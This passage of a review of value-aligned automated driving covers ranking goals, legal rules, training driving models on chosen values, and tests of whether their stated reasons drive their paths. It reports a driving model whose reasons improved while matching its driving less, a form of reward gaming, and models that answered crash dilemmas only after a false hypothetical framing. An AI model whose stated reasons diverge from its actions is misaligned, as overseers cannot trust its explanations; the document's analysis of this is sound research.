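The highway example doesn't rank its three goals, so the car has to choose among them itself. That may be acceptable when only fuel and a few minutes of travel time are at stake. But the paper's only worked domain doesn't show how a ranking would settle a harder conflict.

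Handing the decision to a passenger would not work in the case of the dog. If the dog appears seven metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, the car reaches it in about a second, even under hard braking, which is too soon for any passenger to take in an explanation and decide. Rakow and colleagues address this with a component that estimates the latest moment at which an answer would be useful and starts a prepared manoeuvre if none arrives. The choice of manoeuvre is also a value judgement, since braking in lane gives avoiding the barrier priority over avoiding the dog.

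A handover works better when the car can stop and wait. Under the German federal government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which became law that year, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a minimal-risk state, propose a manoeuvre, and send a human supervisor the data needed to judge it. If a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid line, the car can wait until a person approves crossing the line. Following a slow cyclist would not trigger the rule, because the car can continue lawfully.

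### Finding conflicts and ranking goals

A ranking can cover only the conflicts that developers have thought of. To find conflicts, Rakow and colleagues suggest starting with cautious assumptions about what people value, then building a simple model of the car and the people around it. Software searches the model for situations where goals conflict. Developers show these situations to the people affected, correct the model and repeat the search.

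Suppose cyclists find it intimidating when automated cars pass close by, even at a lawful distance. The search produces examples of such passes, and cyclists shown these passes in different light and on different road surfaces may explain that spray, noise or a blocked path is part of the problem. Developers can then give the car a way to detect discomfort, disable close passes, or give travel time less weight. In this case, any one of these could remove the conflict.

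The search will still miss any conflict that depends on something the model leaves out, such as spray from puddles. To catch these conflicts, Rakow and colleagues rely on monitoring after the car is in service. People report behaviour they dislike, and developers look for the cause in the car's records. This is reasonable when the harm is discomfort, but it is a poor way to find rare conflicts that cause serious harm, because someone has to be harmed before developers learn of the conflict.

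To keep useful records, someone must also know in advance what to store. The German bill requires data from conflict scenarios, especially accidents and near-accidents. Its list of data includes the car's position, speed and acceleration and the weather, but not the distance to other road users, so those data alone wouldn't show how closely a car had passed a cyclist.

After developers find a conflict, someone still has to rank the goals. Damm and colleagues assign a number to each combination of goals. Suppose, for simplicity, that this number is the sum of the goals' individual values, with 100 for keeping people safe, 5 for sparing the dog and 3 for avoiding damage. Steering into the barrier to spare the dog scores 105, and staying in lane to avoid damage scores 103. If avoiding damage is worth 6 instead, staying in lane scores higher, at 106 to 105. The calculation cannot determine whether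 3 or 6 is right.

Rakow and colleagues partly address the problem of upholding values over time by setting patterns, such as putting the environment before efficient driving for more than half of the distance travelled. A developer can check a pattern like this, and it suits emissions, which add up over a journey. It is unsuitable for yielding to pedestrians, because a car could yield to most of them and still hit one.

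### Who sets the priorities?

In an earlier paper, *Brake or Drive* (2023), two of the researchers, Rakow and Schwammberger, propose that lawmakers' values should rank highest, with a manufacturer's considerably lower. An individual user's values would guide smaller choices, such as saving fuel or time. They want public discussion to determine the most important values, but would let a car learn the minor ones from examples. They leave the problem of combining sets of values that partly contradict one another to "future work".

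This order gives the passenger's hurry less weight than other people's safety. It also lets public preferences influence the car's decisions through legislation, whereas a developer who copied survey answers about crash victims would bypass lawmakers. But it helps only if lawmakers rank the values, which they have only partly done so far.

The German bill gives human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable. Otherwise it requires the car to consider the importance of the interests at stake, but it does not rank an animal against a barrier. The bill does help the car decide whether to enter the oncoming lane. The AIhub article treats this option as risking only material damage, but a head-on collision could kill people, and the German rule would require the car to weigh that risk before considering the dog.

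The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten draft safety principles but does not give them a general ranking. Two of them, following the Highway Code and interacting safely with the emergency services, can conflict when an ambulance needs to get past and the only space is on the pavement, where driving is against the Code. The ninth principle restricts a car to the limits it was designed for, but the consultation defines those limits by geography and the vehicle's capability, not by values.

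Traffic law already sets some priorities. For example, a police officer's directions override other rules. Rakow and Schwammberger also cite earlier research on the Highway Code in which a "must" rule outranks a "should" rule. That research left the choice between two "should" rules to the car and didn't specify what happens when two "must" rules conflict.

A complete ranking would still leave technical choices that affect people. In the highway example, raising the threshold for asking the driver from 85 to 95 per cent would interrupt the driver less often but cause more late arrivals. The threshold determines how much say the driver has, although engineers may treat it as a setting to tune.

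### Has anyone tested it?

Nobody has reported testing a value-aligned operational design domain in a car or a simulator, with or without a language model. The refereed short version, *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity* (2026), mentions no test in its abstract. Damm and colleagues tried their earlier method in a small case study, using a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The case study provides evidence that the method can detect conflicts between two cars with clearly stated goals, but it does not provide evidence for the process of collecting values or handing over control.

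Research outside driving has taken the general idea further. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) implemented agents that could depart from an assigned task for moral reasons and compared them in a small simulated search-and-rescue task. Two designs combined moral rules with a concern for outcomes, but one also gave weight to its commitment to the assigned task. The two behaved quite differently, so a developer who specified only the rules and the outcomes would have left an important part of the behaviour undecided. These agents used a conventional planning method, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would follow such a specification.

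### What a language-model planner would need

A language model used as a planner would first have to detect when it was leaving its domain. Ünal and colleagues tested four vision-language models on photographs of 232 road features and conditions, including signs, markings and weather. The test was open-loop and covered only physical conditions. The models found the most features when given definitions, step-by-step instructions and a separate prompt for each type of feature. The photographs showed each feature clearly, mostly in daylight, and the score counted missed features but not false alarms, which could cause needless handovers in a car.

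Recognising a value at stake is a different task. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 1,000 short moral scenarios, none of which tested driving. They then added distracting stories, irrelevant details or old chat messages. The models often listed a different number of morally relevant features as a result, but what they listed stayed similar in meaning. This finding is more encouraging than that of *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which also tested whether models could pick out moral features among irrelevant details.

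Stable answers can still be wrong, since a model may omit spray from every answer about passing a cyclist. A small omission can also hide a conflict. If a model leaves property out of the table for the dog, steering into the barrier appears to meet every goal, so nothing prompts the planner to consult a ranking or ask anyone.

The exit conditions also require reliable confidence estimates. If a model gives journeys an 85 per cent chance of running late, about 85 per cent of them should run late. In the crash dilemmas, confidence depended more on the model than on the moral question, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

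A planner that recognises a conflict must still apply the agreed priorities. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. The models' priorities shifted between the two, mostly in the same directions, and all ten shifted the same way on benevolence and on tradition, two of the ten values. Asking a model to state its ranking is therefore a poor way to check whether it will apply that ranking in a conflict involving a cyclist or a dog.

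*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's changing decisions about the cyclist on the road with a double line. The wording and language of a prompt can also shift a driving choice. Tests should therefore present each conflict to a planner in several wordings and languages, and ask for answers of different lengths, while keeping the facts the same. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) used a similar design outside driving, presenting the same conflict in forms that ranged from a one-token answer to a task with several rounds of tool use.

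The pass mark would have to be high. Suppose a planner follows the ranking in 95 per cent of its decisions and makes a new decision every second. If its errors are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of following the ranking throughout a ten-second manoeuvre.

Developers could reduce this problem by keeping the ranking outside the language model. The model would fill in a table like the one for the dog, and ordinary software would use the agreed ranking to choose the action. A change of wording could still alter the entries but not the ranking, and an engineer could see which entry had changed.

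## Training a model on chosen values

Developers can train values into a model instead of stating them in a prompt or keeping them in separate software. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Developers hope the model will then act on those values however the prompt is worded.

To train a model on chosen values, a developer needs examples of the right behaviour. Recordings of drivers are plentiful, but they include speeding and failures to yield. Examples written to fit explicit values avoid that problem, but someone has to choose the values. People can also compare possible paths and pick the better one, but the model then learns those people's preferences.

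### Copying drivers

Most driving models start by imitating recordings. In their survey of later training methods, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the goal of imitation as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

In the formula, $o_i$ is a recorded scene, $y_i$ is what the driver did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ penalises any difference between the model's output and the driver's action. If the driver drove at 55 in a 40 zone, the formula penalises the model for keeping to 40.

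Training a model to imitate recorded drivers aligns it with how people drive, including their bad habits, and can exaggerate those habits. Suppose 40 per cent of recorded drivers slow down for a pedestrian standing at the kerb. A model that fits the recordings perfectly assigns a 40 per cent probability to slowing down. If the planner always takes the most probable path, it never slows down in this situation.

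Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that models trained on everybody's driving mainly reproduce the most common behaviour. They collected drives in one style and rewarded their model for staying close to those drives, which made its planned paths more aggressive. The model still learns by imitating a selected group of drivers, although they describe the method as human feedback. This aligns the car with a passenger who likes to drive that way, without considering the preferences of other road users.

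### Adding rules to the recordings

Jaisankar and Tandel (2025), in *Align2Act*, tried to teach a planner how a careful driver reasons, as well as what path to take. They started from LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and used drives from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded urban driving. To save computing power, they kept the original weights fixed and trained about 42 million added ones.

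The model receives a written description of the car's recent motion, up to 32 nearby road users, the traffic lights, the speed limit and an instruction such as "decelerate to yield". It then writes out four steps, in which it picks a provisional manoeuvre, predicts where other road users will be, checks the lights, speed limit and lane boundaries, and settles on an action. In the second step, any road user within 3 metres counts as a potential hazard and any within 1.5 metres as critical. Finally, the model outputs the path.

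The table shows scores out of 100 on a random set of nuPlan scenes. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner matches the human driver's path. The closed-loop scores measure how well the car drives in simulation.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others don't react | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align2Act | 85.2 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| Align2Act without the four steps | 61.2 | 46.9 | 42.5 |
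| PlanTF (learned, no language model) | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 46.3 | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 94.0 | 75.9 |

PDM-Closed matched human paths about half as well as Align2Act did, yet it beat Align2Act by about 20 to 25 points in simulation. Similarity to a human driver is evidently a poor guide to driving quality as this benchmark defines it. Even the recorded human path scored only 75.9 when the other cars reacted, probably because a replay can't adjust to them.

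The four steps seem to help a great deal, but their gain of more than 20 points on the random set of scenes may be partly an accident of how the version without them ran. That version scored higher on a deliberately difficult set than on the random set on all three measures, which no other planner in the comparison did. On the difficult set, the steps added only two or three points in closed-loop tests.

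The description of the training is also hard to believe as written. The dataset has about a million examples, and six passes through the training data took about 12 hours on one modest graphics processor. Using every example would have required processing about 140 per second, far more than such a processor can handle with a model of this size. The training probably used a small part of the data.

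Align2Act has two targets, the recorded drivers and the rules that Jaisankar and Tandel wrote into the steps, and these can conflict. If a recorded driver speeds, the written steps advise against accelerating, but the path to be copied still shows the driver speeding. The overall scores don't show which target the model follows when they conflict. The test scenes came from the same collection as the training data, so the results don't show whether the rules would work on another city's roads.

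### Values written as a formula

A more explicit approach is to write the values as a formula and generate the training examples from it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a study first posted in 2025, did this with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The self-interested version should maximise

$$u_{\text{econ}}(x,\hat{y}) = \sum_{\zeta} \eta(x,\hat{y},\zeta)\,\pi_{\text{own}}(\zeta)$$

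$x$ is the player's strategy in a game, and $\hat{y}$ is what the player believes about the other player's strategy. $\zeta$ is a possible sequence of moves, $\eta$ is its probability, and $\pi_{\text{own}}$ is the player's own payoff from it. The formula is simply the player's expected payoff. The moral version should maximise

$$u_{\text{kant}}(x,\hat{y},\kappa) = (1-\kappa)\sum_{\zeta} \eta(x,\hat{y},\zeta)\,\pi_{\text{own}}(\zeta) + \kappa\sum_{\zeta} \eta(x,x,\zeta)\,\pi_{\text{own}}(\zeta)$$

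The second sum replaces the belief $\hat{y}$ with $x$, so it is what the player would get if the other player followed the same strategy. This reflects Kant's idea that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much this sum counts, and Lu and colleagues chose 0.5.

The effect of $\kappa$ is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, using numbers from one of the study's games.

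| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 65 | 10 |
| **Defect** | 90 | 25 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time, and this player expects the other to cooperate 30 per cent of the time. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 10, or 26.5, and defecting has one of 44.5. A self-interested player defects. If both did the same thing, however, cooperating would pay 65 and defecting 25. The moral player therefore cooperates when

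$$26.5(1-\kappa) + 65\kappa > 44.5(1-\kappa) + 25\kappa$$

This simplifies to $40\kappa > 18(1-\kappa)$, so cooperation becomes best once $\kappa$ exceeds 18/58, or about 0.31. At $\kappa = 0.5$, cooperating scores 45.75 and defecting scores 34.75.

The same formula works badly at the crossroads, where two cars get −3 each if both slow down and −100 each if both keep going. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, even if the other car is certain to slow down, a moral car scores −3 for slowing and −50 for going. Two such cars would both slow down, unless their strategies could include a convention such as "go if you are on the right".

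### Four hundred games

Lu and colleagues trained each version on 400 synthetic examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each example had different payoffs and included the full calculation and the best strategy. The assumed beliefs about the other player came from an experiment with human subjects, but no person judged the right move. For about 80 per cent of the examples, they kept only games where the chosen formula gave a different answer from alternatives such as pure altruism.

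Before training, GPT-4o cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. Describing the desired character in the prompt didn't make it respond consistently to the payoffs. After training, the self-interested version never returned the other player's cooperation, while the moral version returned it 89 per cent of the time.

The self-interested version followed its formula less closely when it moved first. It always cooperated, even when its stated beliefs made defecting the better choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of its training games had rewarded cooperating first. They also estimated $\kappa$ from each version's choices. The estimate for the moral version was 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. The estimate for the self-interested version was 0.17, while its target was zero. GPT-4o had started at 0.05, so by this measure the training moved it away from its target.

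### From games to crashes

The researchers then gave the models crash dilemmas, which they call the Moral Machine, although the questions come from the earlier study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan on which cars people would endorse and buy. The test was open-loop and used written questions. Each model answered each set of questions in 200 separate sessions.

The models often refused to answer, so Lu and colleagues added a system prompt saying that the scenarios were part of a hypothetical study and could cause no real harm. That assurance would be false in a real car, so the answers are weak evidence of what these models would choose in traffic. Lu and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's safety training may have shaped the answers.

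One set of questions involved a single passenger and ten pedestrians. In every session, all three models, including the untrained GPT-4o, gave swerving and killing the passenger as the moral choice. Between 74 and 79 per cent of people had given the same answer. The training made no visible difference to this judgement.

Differences appeared when the models took the role of a car buyer who is riding with a family member or a coworker, with 20 pedestrians in the way. The table shows the average willingness to buy on a scale from 0 to 100. The human figures for the car that saves more lives were read from a published graph.

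| Car and companion | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Moral | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves more lives, family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Saves more lives, coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues consider the self-interested model's drop from 88 to 20 consistent with its training, because the personal stakes are higher with a relative on board. But the formula includes only the player's own payoff, not a relative's. The buyer is in the car both times and would die if it swerved, so a buyer who followed the formula would want the protective car in both cases. This model had almost no interest in it.

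The average of 20 also doesn't show how the model's answers were distributed. The published spread exactly matches 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0. A model that answers the same question sometimes with complete willingness and sometimes with none doesn't seem to have a settled preference.

The moral model's answers were steadier, but they were also close to those of the untrained GPT-4o, so the training may have contributed little. Nor is it clear that they follow from the formula. One way to apply it is to give death a payoff of −1 and survival 0, and to imagine that the buyer could equally well have been any of the 22 people involved. If everyone had life-saving cars, the buyer's chance of dying would be 2/22, and with protective cars it would be 20/22. But the buyer also knows that its own life-saving car would kill it in this crash. That car is the better choice only if

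$$\kappa\left(\tfrac{20}{22} - \tfrac{2}{22}\right) > 1 - \kappa$$

which requires $\kappa$ to exceed 0.55. At the chosen weight of 0.5, the buyer should slightly prefer the protective car. Other assumptions would give other answers, and the training examples contained nothing to settle which ones the model should use.

A pricing game gave better evidence that the training carried over to new situations. Two copies of a model acted as competing sellers, with instructions that stressed long-run profit. The average price was 1.84 for GPT-4o, 1.73 for the self-interested version and 1.64 for the moral one. Full competition would give a price of 1.47, and a monopoly 1.93. Each average comes from only three runs. The training therefore changed behaviour outside the original game, but a developer who knew the formula could not have predicted the answers about cars.

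### Asking people which path is better

Many values are hard to write as a formula, such as how much room a pedestrian should get. People may still recognise the better of two paths when they see them. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on such choices by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^w}{\pi^w_{\text{ref}}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^l}{\pi^l_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

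Here $\pi^w$ and $\pi^l$ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred path and the rejected one, and the versions marked "ref" are the probabilities before this training. $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from those earlier probabilities, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the preferred path yields and the rejected one doesn't, the model first gives them 20 and 40 per cent, and $\beta$ is 1. The loss is then 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.22.

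*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Waymo, applied this to a model that predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. The model generates small movements one after another, much as a language model generates words. The paper used a Waymo collection of driving scenes in which people scored three paths per scene from 0 to 10. A new path gets roughly the score of the rated path it most resembles.

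| Training | Rater score | Average distance from people's favourite path |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then people's comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's comparisons | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training the model to copy the top-rated path raised its score by 0.55, and training it on people's comparisons added another 0.17. The test was open-loop and used other scenes from the same collection.

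In the last row, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the best of 12 paths proposed by the model, and training on its choices produced a higher rater score than training on people's comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's judgements were more informative because they provided up to 11 pairs per scene, compared with three from people. The experiment changed both the judge and the number of pairs, so it can't separate their effects. Training on people's comparisons still brought the model closer to the path people liked best.

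Xu and colleagues argue that plain imitation can neglect things people value, such as yielding to pedestrians. Yet in the scene they use to illustrate the improvement, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing, and the retrained model makes faster progress while the earlier models hold back. Raters may well prefer the faster progress, but the score doesn't include the pedestrian's preference, which might differ.

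Comparisons don't always come from people. Yang and colleagues describe methods that build the pairs from safety rules, from a vision-language model's choices, or from moments when a human driver took over. *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already replaced human feedback with GPT-3.5 in a motorway simulator. The driving agent earned a reward whenever its action matched GPT-3.5's choice. The researchers specified in the prompt whether GPT-3.5 should put efficiency or safety first, so the agent was aligned with the priority they had written.

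When people judge a model's choices, the number of judges matters. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used two raters from a college population to train a small network, again not a language model, on 200 imaginary crashes. The network could stay in lane, swerve left or swerve right. After training on the raters' comparisons, it chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5 per cent of test cases, compared with a peak of 90.3 per cent without their feedback. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and that the network faithfully learned this preference.

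A failure of training could explain the result just as well. The network never swerved left, although that was the least deadly action in half the scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice wouldn't obviously favour right over left. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the learned reward levelled off while the real outcomes kept getting worse, which they attribute to overfitting to noise in the raters' choices. They acknowledge that two people's preferences can't represent the public's.

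The best evidence of transfer to new roads comes from *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), a study of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to plan paths. A version trained only on drives in Japan, where traffic keeps left, scored 7.74 on the American scenes in Waymo's collection. The path the recorded car actually took scored 8.13, so even copying the recorded driving perfectly would have fallen short of what the raters liked best.

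That transfer came from imitation, before any training on human ratings. Rowe and colleagues then used people's ratings of 479 American scenes as a reward, which raised the full model's score on a separate test set from 7.91 to 7.99. This test was also open-loop. Its scenes were again American, so it doesn't show whether a model tuned to those raters would suit pedestrians in Japan.

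## Do the reasons a driving model states govern what it does?

Some driving models write a reason before they output a path. At a crossing, such a model might write "slowing for the pedestrian at the kerb" and then slow down. If the reason helps to produce the path, training the model to give considerate reasons also trains it to drive considerately. But if the path comes from something else, the training changes only the words, and the model could give a considerate reason and still drive past a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

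The driving models in this section write their own reasons, whereas in the cyclist experiment people added human reasons to GPT-4.1's prompt. Developers offer the models' reasons as an account of their driving. NVIDIA says the causes its Alpamayo models write make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". Two studies from 2026 tested how well such reasons match the paths of recent models and how much they influence those paths. Both studies were open-loop and used recorded drives and edited images.

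### Three ways to connect words to motion

Alpamayo has two parts: a vision-language model that writes the reason and a separate path generator that produces the trajectory. In version 1.5, released in March 2026, the first has 8.2 billion parameters and the second has 2.3 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes what NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, usually one sentence such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk".

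*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the technical report on the first version, describes how the model produces a path after it writes a reason. The generator starts with random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in ten small steps into a path for roughly the next six seconds. Each step uses the vision-language model's internal record of the images, the motion and the written reason. The reason can influence the path, but so can the images directly, and the design does not ensure that the reason has any effect.

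NVIDIA's researchers prepared the training reasons for Alpamayo more carefully than earlier projects had. They criticise older collections for vague advice, irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and causes that had not yet appeared when the driver acted. Their labellers chose a moment about half a second before the driver changed behaviour and listed causes visible in the two seconds before that moment. Then they watched what the driver did and wrote a sentence linking the causes to the action. Models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels in a similar way. The labels are still reconstructions from video, so Alpamayo learns to write reasons that fit what a driver did but may not be the driver's own.

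AutoVLA (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) writes its reasoning and then, in the same sequence, ten action tokens, each standing for one of 2,048 standard half-second movements. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the reasoning could directly affect how the car moves. The model also receives a navigation instruction such as "Turn Left". A larger model, given the driver's actual manoeuvre as a hint, wrote most of the reasoning used in training. Later training rewarded good driving and short reasoning, but not agreement between the reasoning and the driving.

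*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects stated reasons to driving less directly. A language model answers a series of questions about the scene, then condenses the whole exchange into one "planning token", a list of numbers that people can't read. A separate planner generates the path from this token, so the written answers can affect the path only through it. The token also carries information from the images.

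### Better reasons that fit the driving less well

*Alpamayo-R1* contains an early warning about judging a model by its reasons. The researchers took a small, half-billion-parameter version that had learned by imitation and trained it further with three rewards. For the first, another language model scored each written reason from 0 to 5 against a reference reason. For the second, a simple program translated the path into basic manoeuvres, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and checked whether they matched the text. The third penalised unsafe paths.

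| What the training rewarded | Score for reasons (0–5) | Share of reasons that matched the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and a match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, a match and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded the driving model only for giving good reasons, its reasons became much better but matched its path less often. The language model that scored the reasons never saw the path, so the driving model could raise its score without driving differently. Anyone who read only the reasons would have thought the model was much better aligned.

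Rewarding the model when its stated reasons matched its driving raised the share of matches to 0.85. But a model can earn that reward by changing its driving to fit its reasons or by changing its reasons to fit its driving, and the score is the same in both cases. NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats this gain as 37 per cent, although the figure comes from a model about a twentieth of the size, and the card still contains a reminder to update it.

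### Editing the reasons

Changing a model's stated reason while keeping everything else the same directly tests whether the reason affects the model's path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, October 2026) did this with Alpamayo 1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and ORION. An earlier study by Song and colleagues compared the planning of driving models trained with and without written reasoning. That comparison can show whether learning to write reasons helps a model plan, but not whether a trained model uses the reason it has just written.

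Manalu and colleagues first let each model write its reason and output a path. Then they replaced the reason with an edited version and had the same model produce a new path from the same images, motion history and random seed. The table illustrates their edits on one sentence.

| Edit | "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" becomes |
|---|---|
| Rewrite | "Speed up because the pedestrian has left the crosswalk" |
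| Negate | "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to stop" |
| Swap | A decision from another scene, such as "accelerate to follow the car ahead" |
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | A row of full stops of the same length |
| Paraphrase | "Come to a halt and let the person on the crosswalk go first" |

The paraphrase is there because a model may react to any change of wording, even a harmless one. For each scene, the researchers subtracted its effect from the effect of the other edit:

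$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

$a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows the model's own reason, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, and $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after the paraphrase. $D$ is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths.

Finally, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the camera images, which moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. For example, if negating a reason moved the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.3, the change of meaning would account for 0.6 metres, or about 18 per cent of the camera effect.

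The next table gives the results as percentages of the camera effect. The Alpamayo models ran on 349 recorded events from an NVIDIA collection, ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM collection, and AutoVLA on both.

| Model | Rewrite | Negate | Swap | Delete | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA scenes | 10 | 1 | 4 | 26 | 17 |
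| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| ORION | −1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes of content, but even the strongest edit had only 19.46 per cent of the camera effect when measured along the whole path, and about 23 per cent when measured at its end. Deleting the reason had no more effect than rewording it, possibly because Alpamayo's own reason usually agrees with what the images already suggest. Deleting it would then remove nothing the path generator needs, while a contradictory reason would change the path. If so, the reason can influence the path but seldom needs to in ordinary driving.

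Removing AutoVLA's stated reason affected its driving more than replacing it with a wrong one. This may have little to do with reasoning, because AutoVLA's training examples contained either full reasoning or a short standard phrase indicating that none was needed, so a blank was unfamiliar input. ORION showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Rewriting its justification to recommend a different manoeuvre changed its path no more than paraphrasing it did.

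Manalu and colleagues treat the two Alpamayo models as a comparison of training methods, because only the later one received reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. That training may have made Alpamayo 1.5 more responsive to what it writes. But NVIDIA also changed the underlying vision-language model between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

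### Is 19 per cent too little?

A planner should depend far more on its cameras than on one sentence, because it can't locate the kerb from the words "turn right". Blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the signals, so a small percentage by comparison doesn't prove a fault. The figure also doesn't mean that the reason supplies 19 per cent of the decision.

Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's reasons moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres. At a crossing, the important result is whether the car still stops after someone has edited "stop" into "proceed", and an average distance doesn't show this. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 71 metres in 6.4 seconds. If it brakes firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, it stops after about 21 metres, so the two paths end 50 metres apart. The 2.1-metre average could therefore come from a car that fails to stop in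 4 per cent of scenes and is unaffected in the rest, or from a shift of about two metres in every scene.

The direction of the shift also matters. Moving two metres sideways can put the car in the oncoming lane, while the same distance along the road is less than a fifth of a second of travel at that speed. Manalu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger displacement doesn't necessarily mean the driving is worse, let alone more dangerous.

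Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase can also make the effect of meaning look too small. Suppose any rewording shifts the path by a metre in an unpredictable direction, and changing the meaning shifts it by another metre at right angles to the first. The total shift is 1.41 metres, so the subtraction leaves only 0.41 metres. How much this matters depends on the size of the paraphrase effect, which the published results combine with the effects of the other edits.

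Another problem is that the edited reasons often contradict the images. A model would rarely write "the path ahead is clear" with a pedestrian in front of it, so its response to that sentence may not show how it uses the sentences it does write. Ignoring the false sentence might be the safer response. The experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasons from one that checks them against the camera images. The paraphrase doesn't solve this because it controls only for new wording.

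### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with their paths. For every scene in which the reason gave a definite direction, left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side of the car's starting direction. AutoVLA's path matched its reason in 187 of 202 such scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on the NVIDIA scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

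On DriveLM, AutoVLA's movements matched its words over 90 per cent of the time, yet changing the words hardly changed its path. Both results are possible because the words and the motion can share a cause. If the navigation instruction is "Turn Left", the model can use it both to write that it is turning left and to choose its movements. The training examples encouraged this because the larger model that wrote their reasons was given the driver's manoeuvre. If a researcher changes "left" to "right" in the model's text, the instruction still reads "Turn Left" and the car still turns left.

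Suppose a model's words always follow the instruction, and the car's path follows it 93 per cent of the time without using the words. The words and the path will still agree 93 per cent of the time. A high rate of agreement makes a stated reason useful for predicting the next few seconds, but it doesn't show why the car acts as it does.

The low figures for Alpamayo are harder to interpret than they look. Its reasons often describe a "nudge", a small temporary shift to leave room for an obstacle. The car then returns to its line, so the nudge may not be visible at the end of the path. Bends also move the car sideways. Driving 50 metres round a bend with a radius of 200 metres shifts the car about 6 metres to one side, which hides a half-metre nudge the other way. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore instructed their labelling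 model not to treat sideways offset alone as evidence of a manoeuvre.

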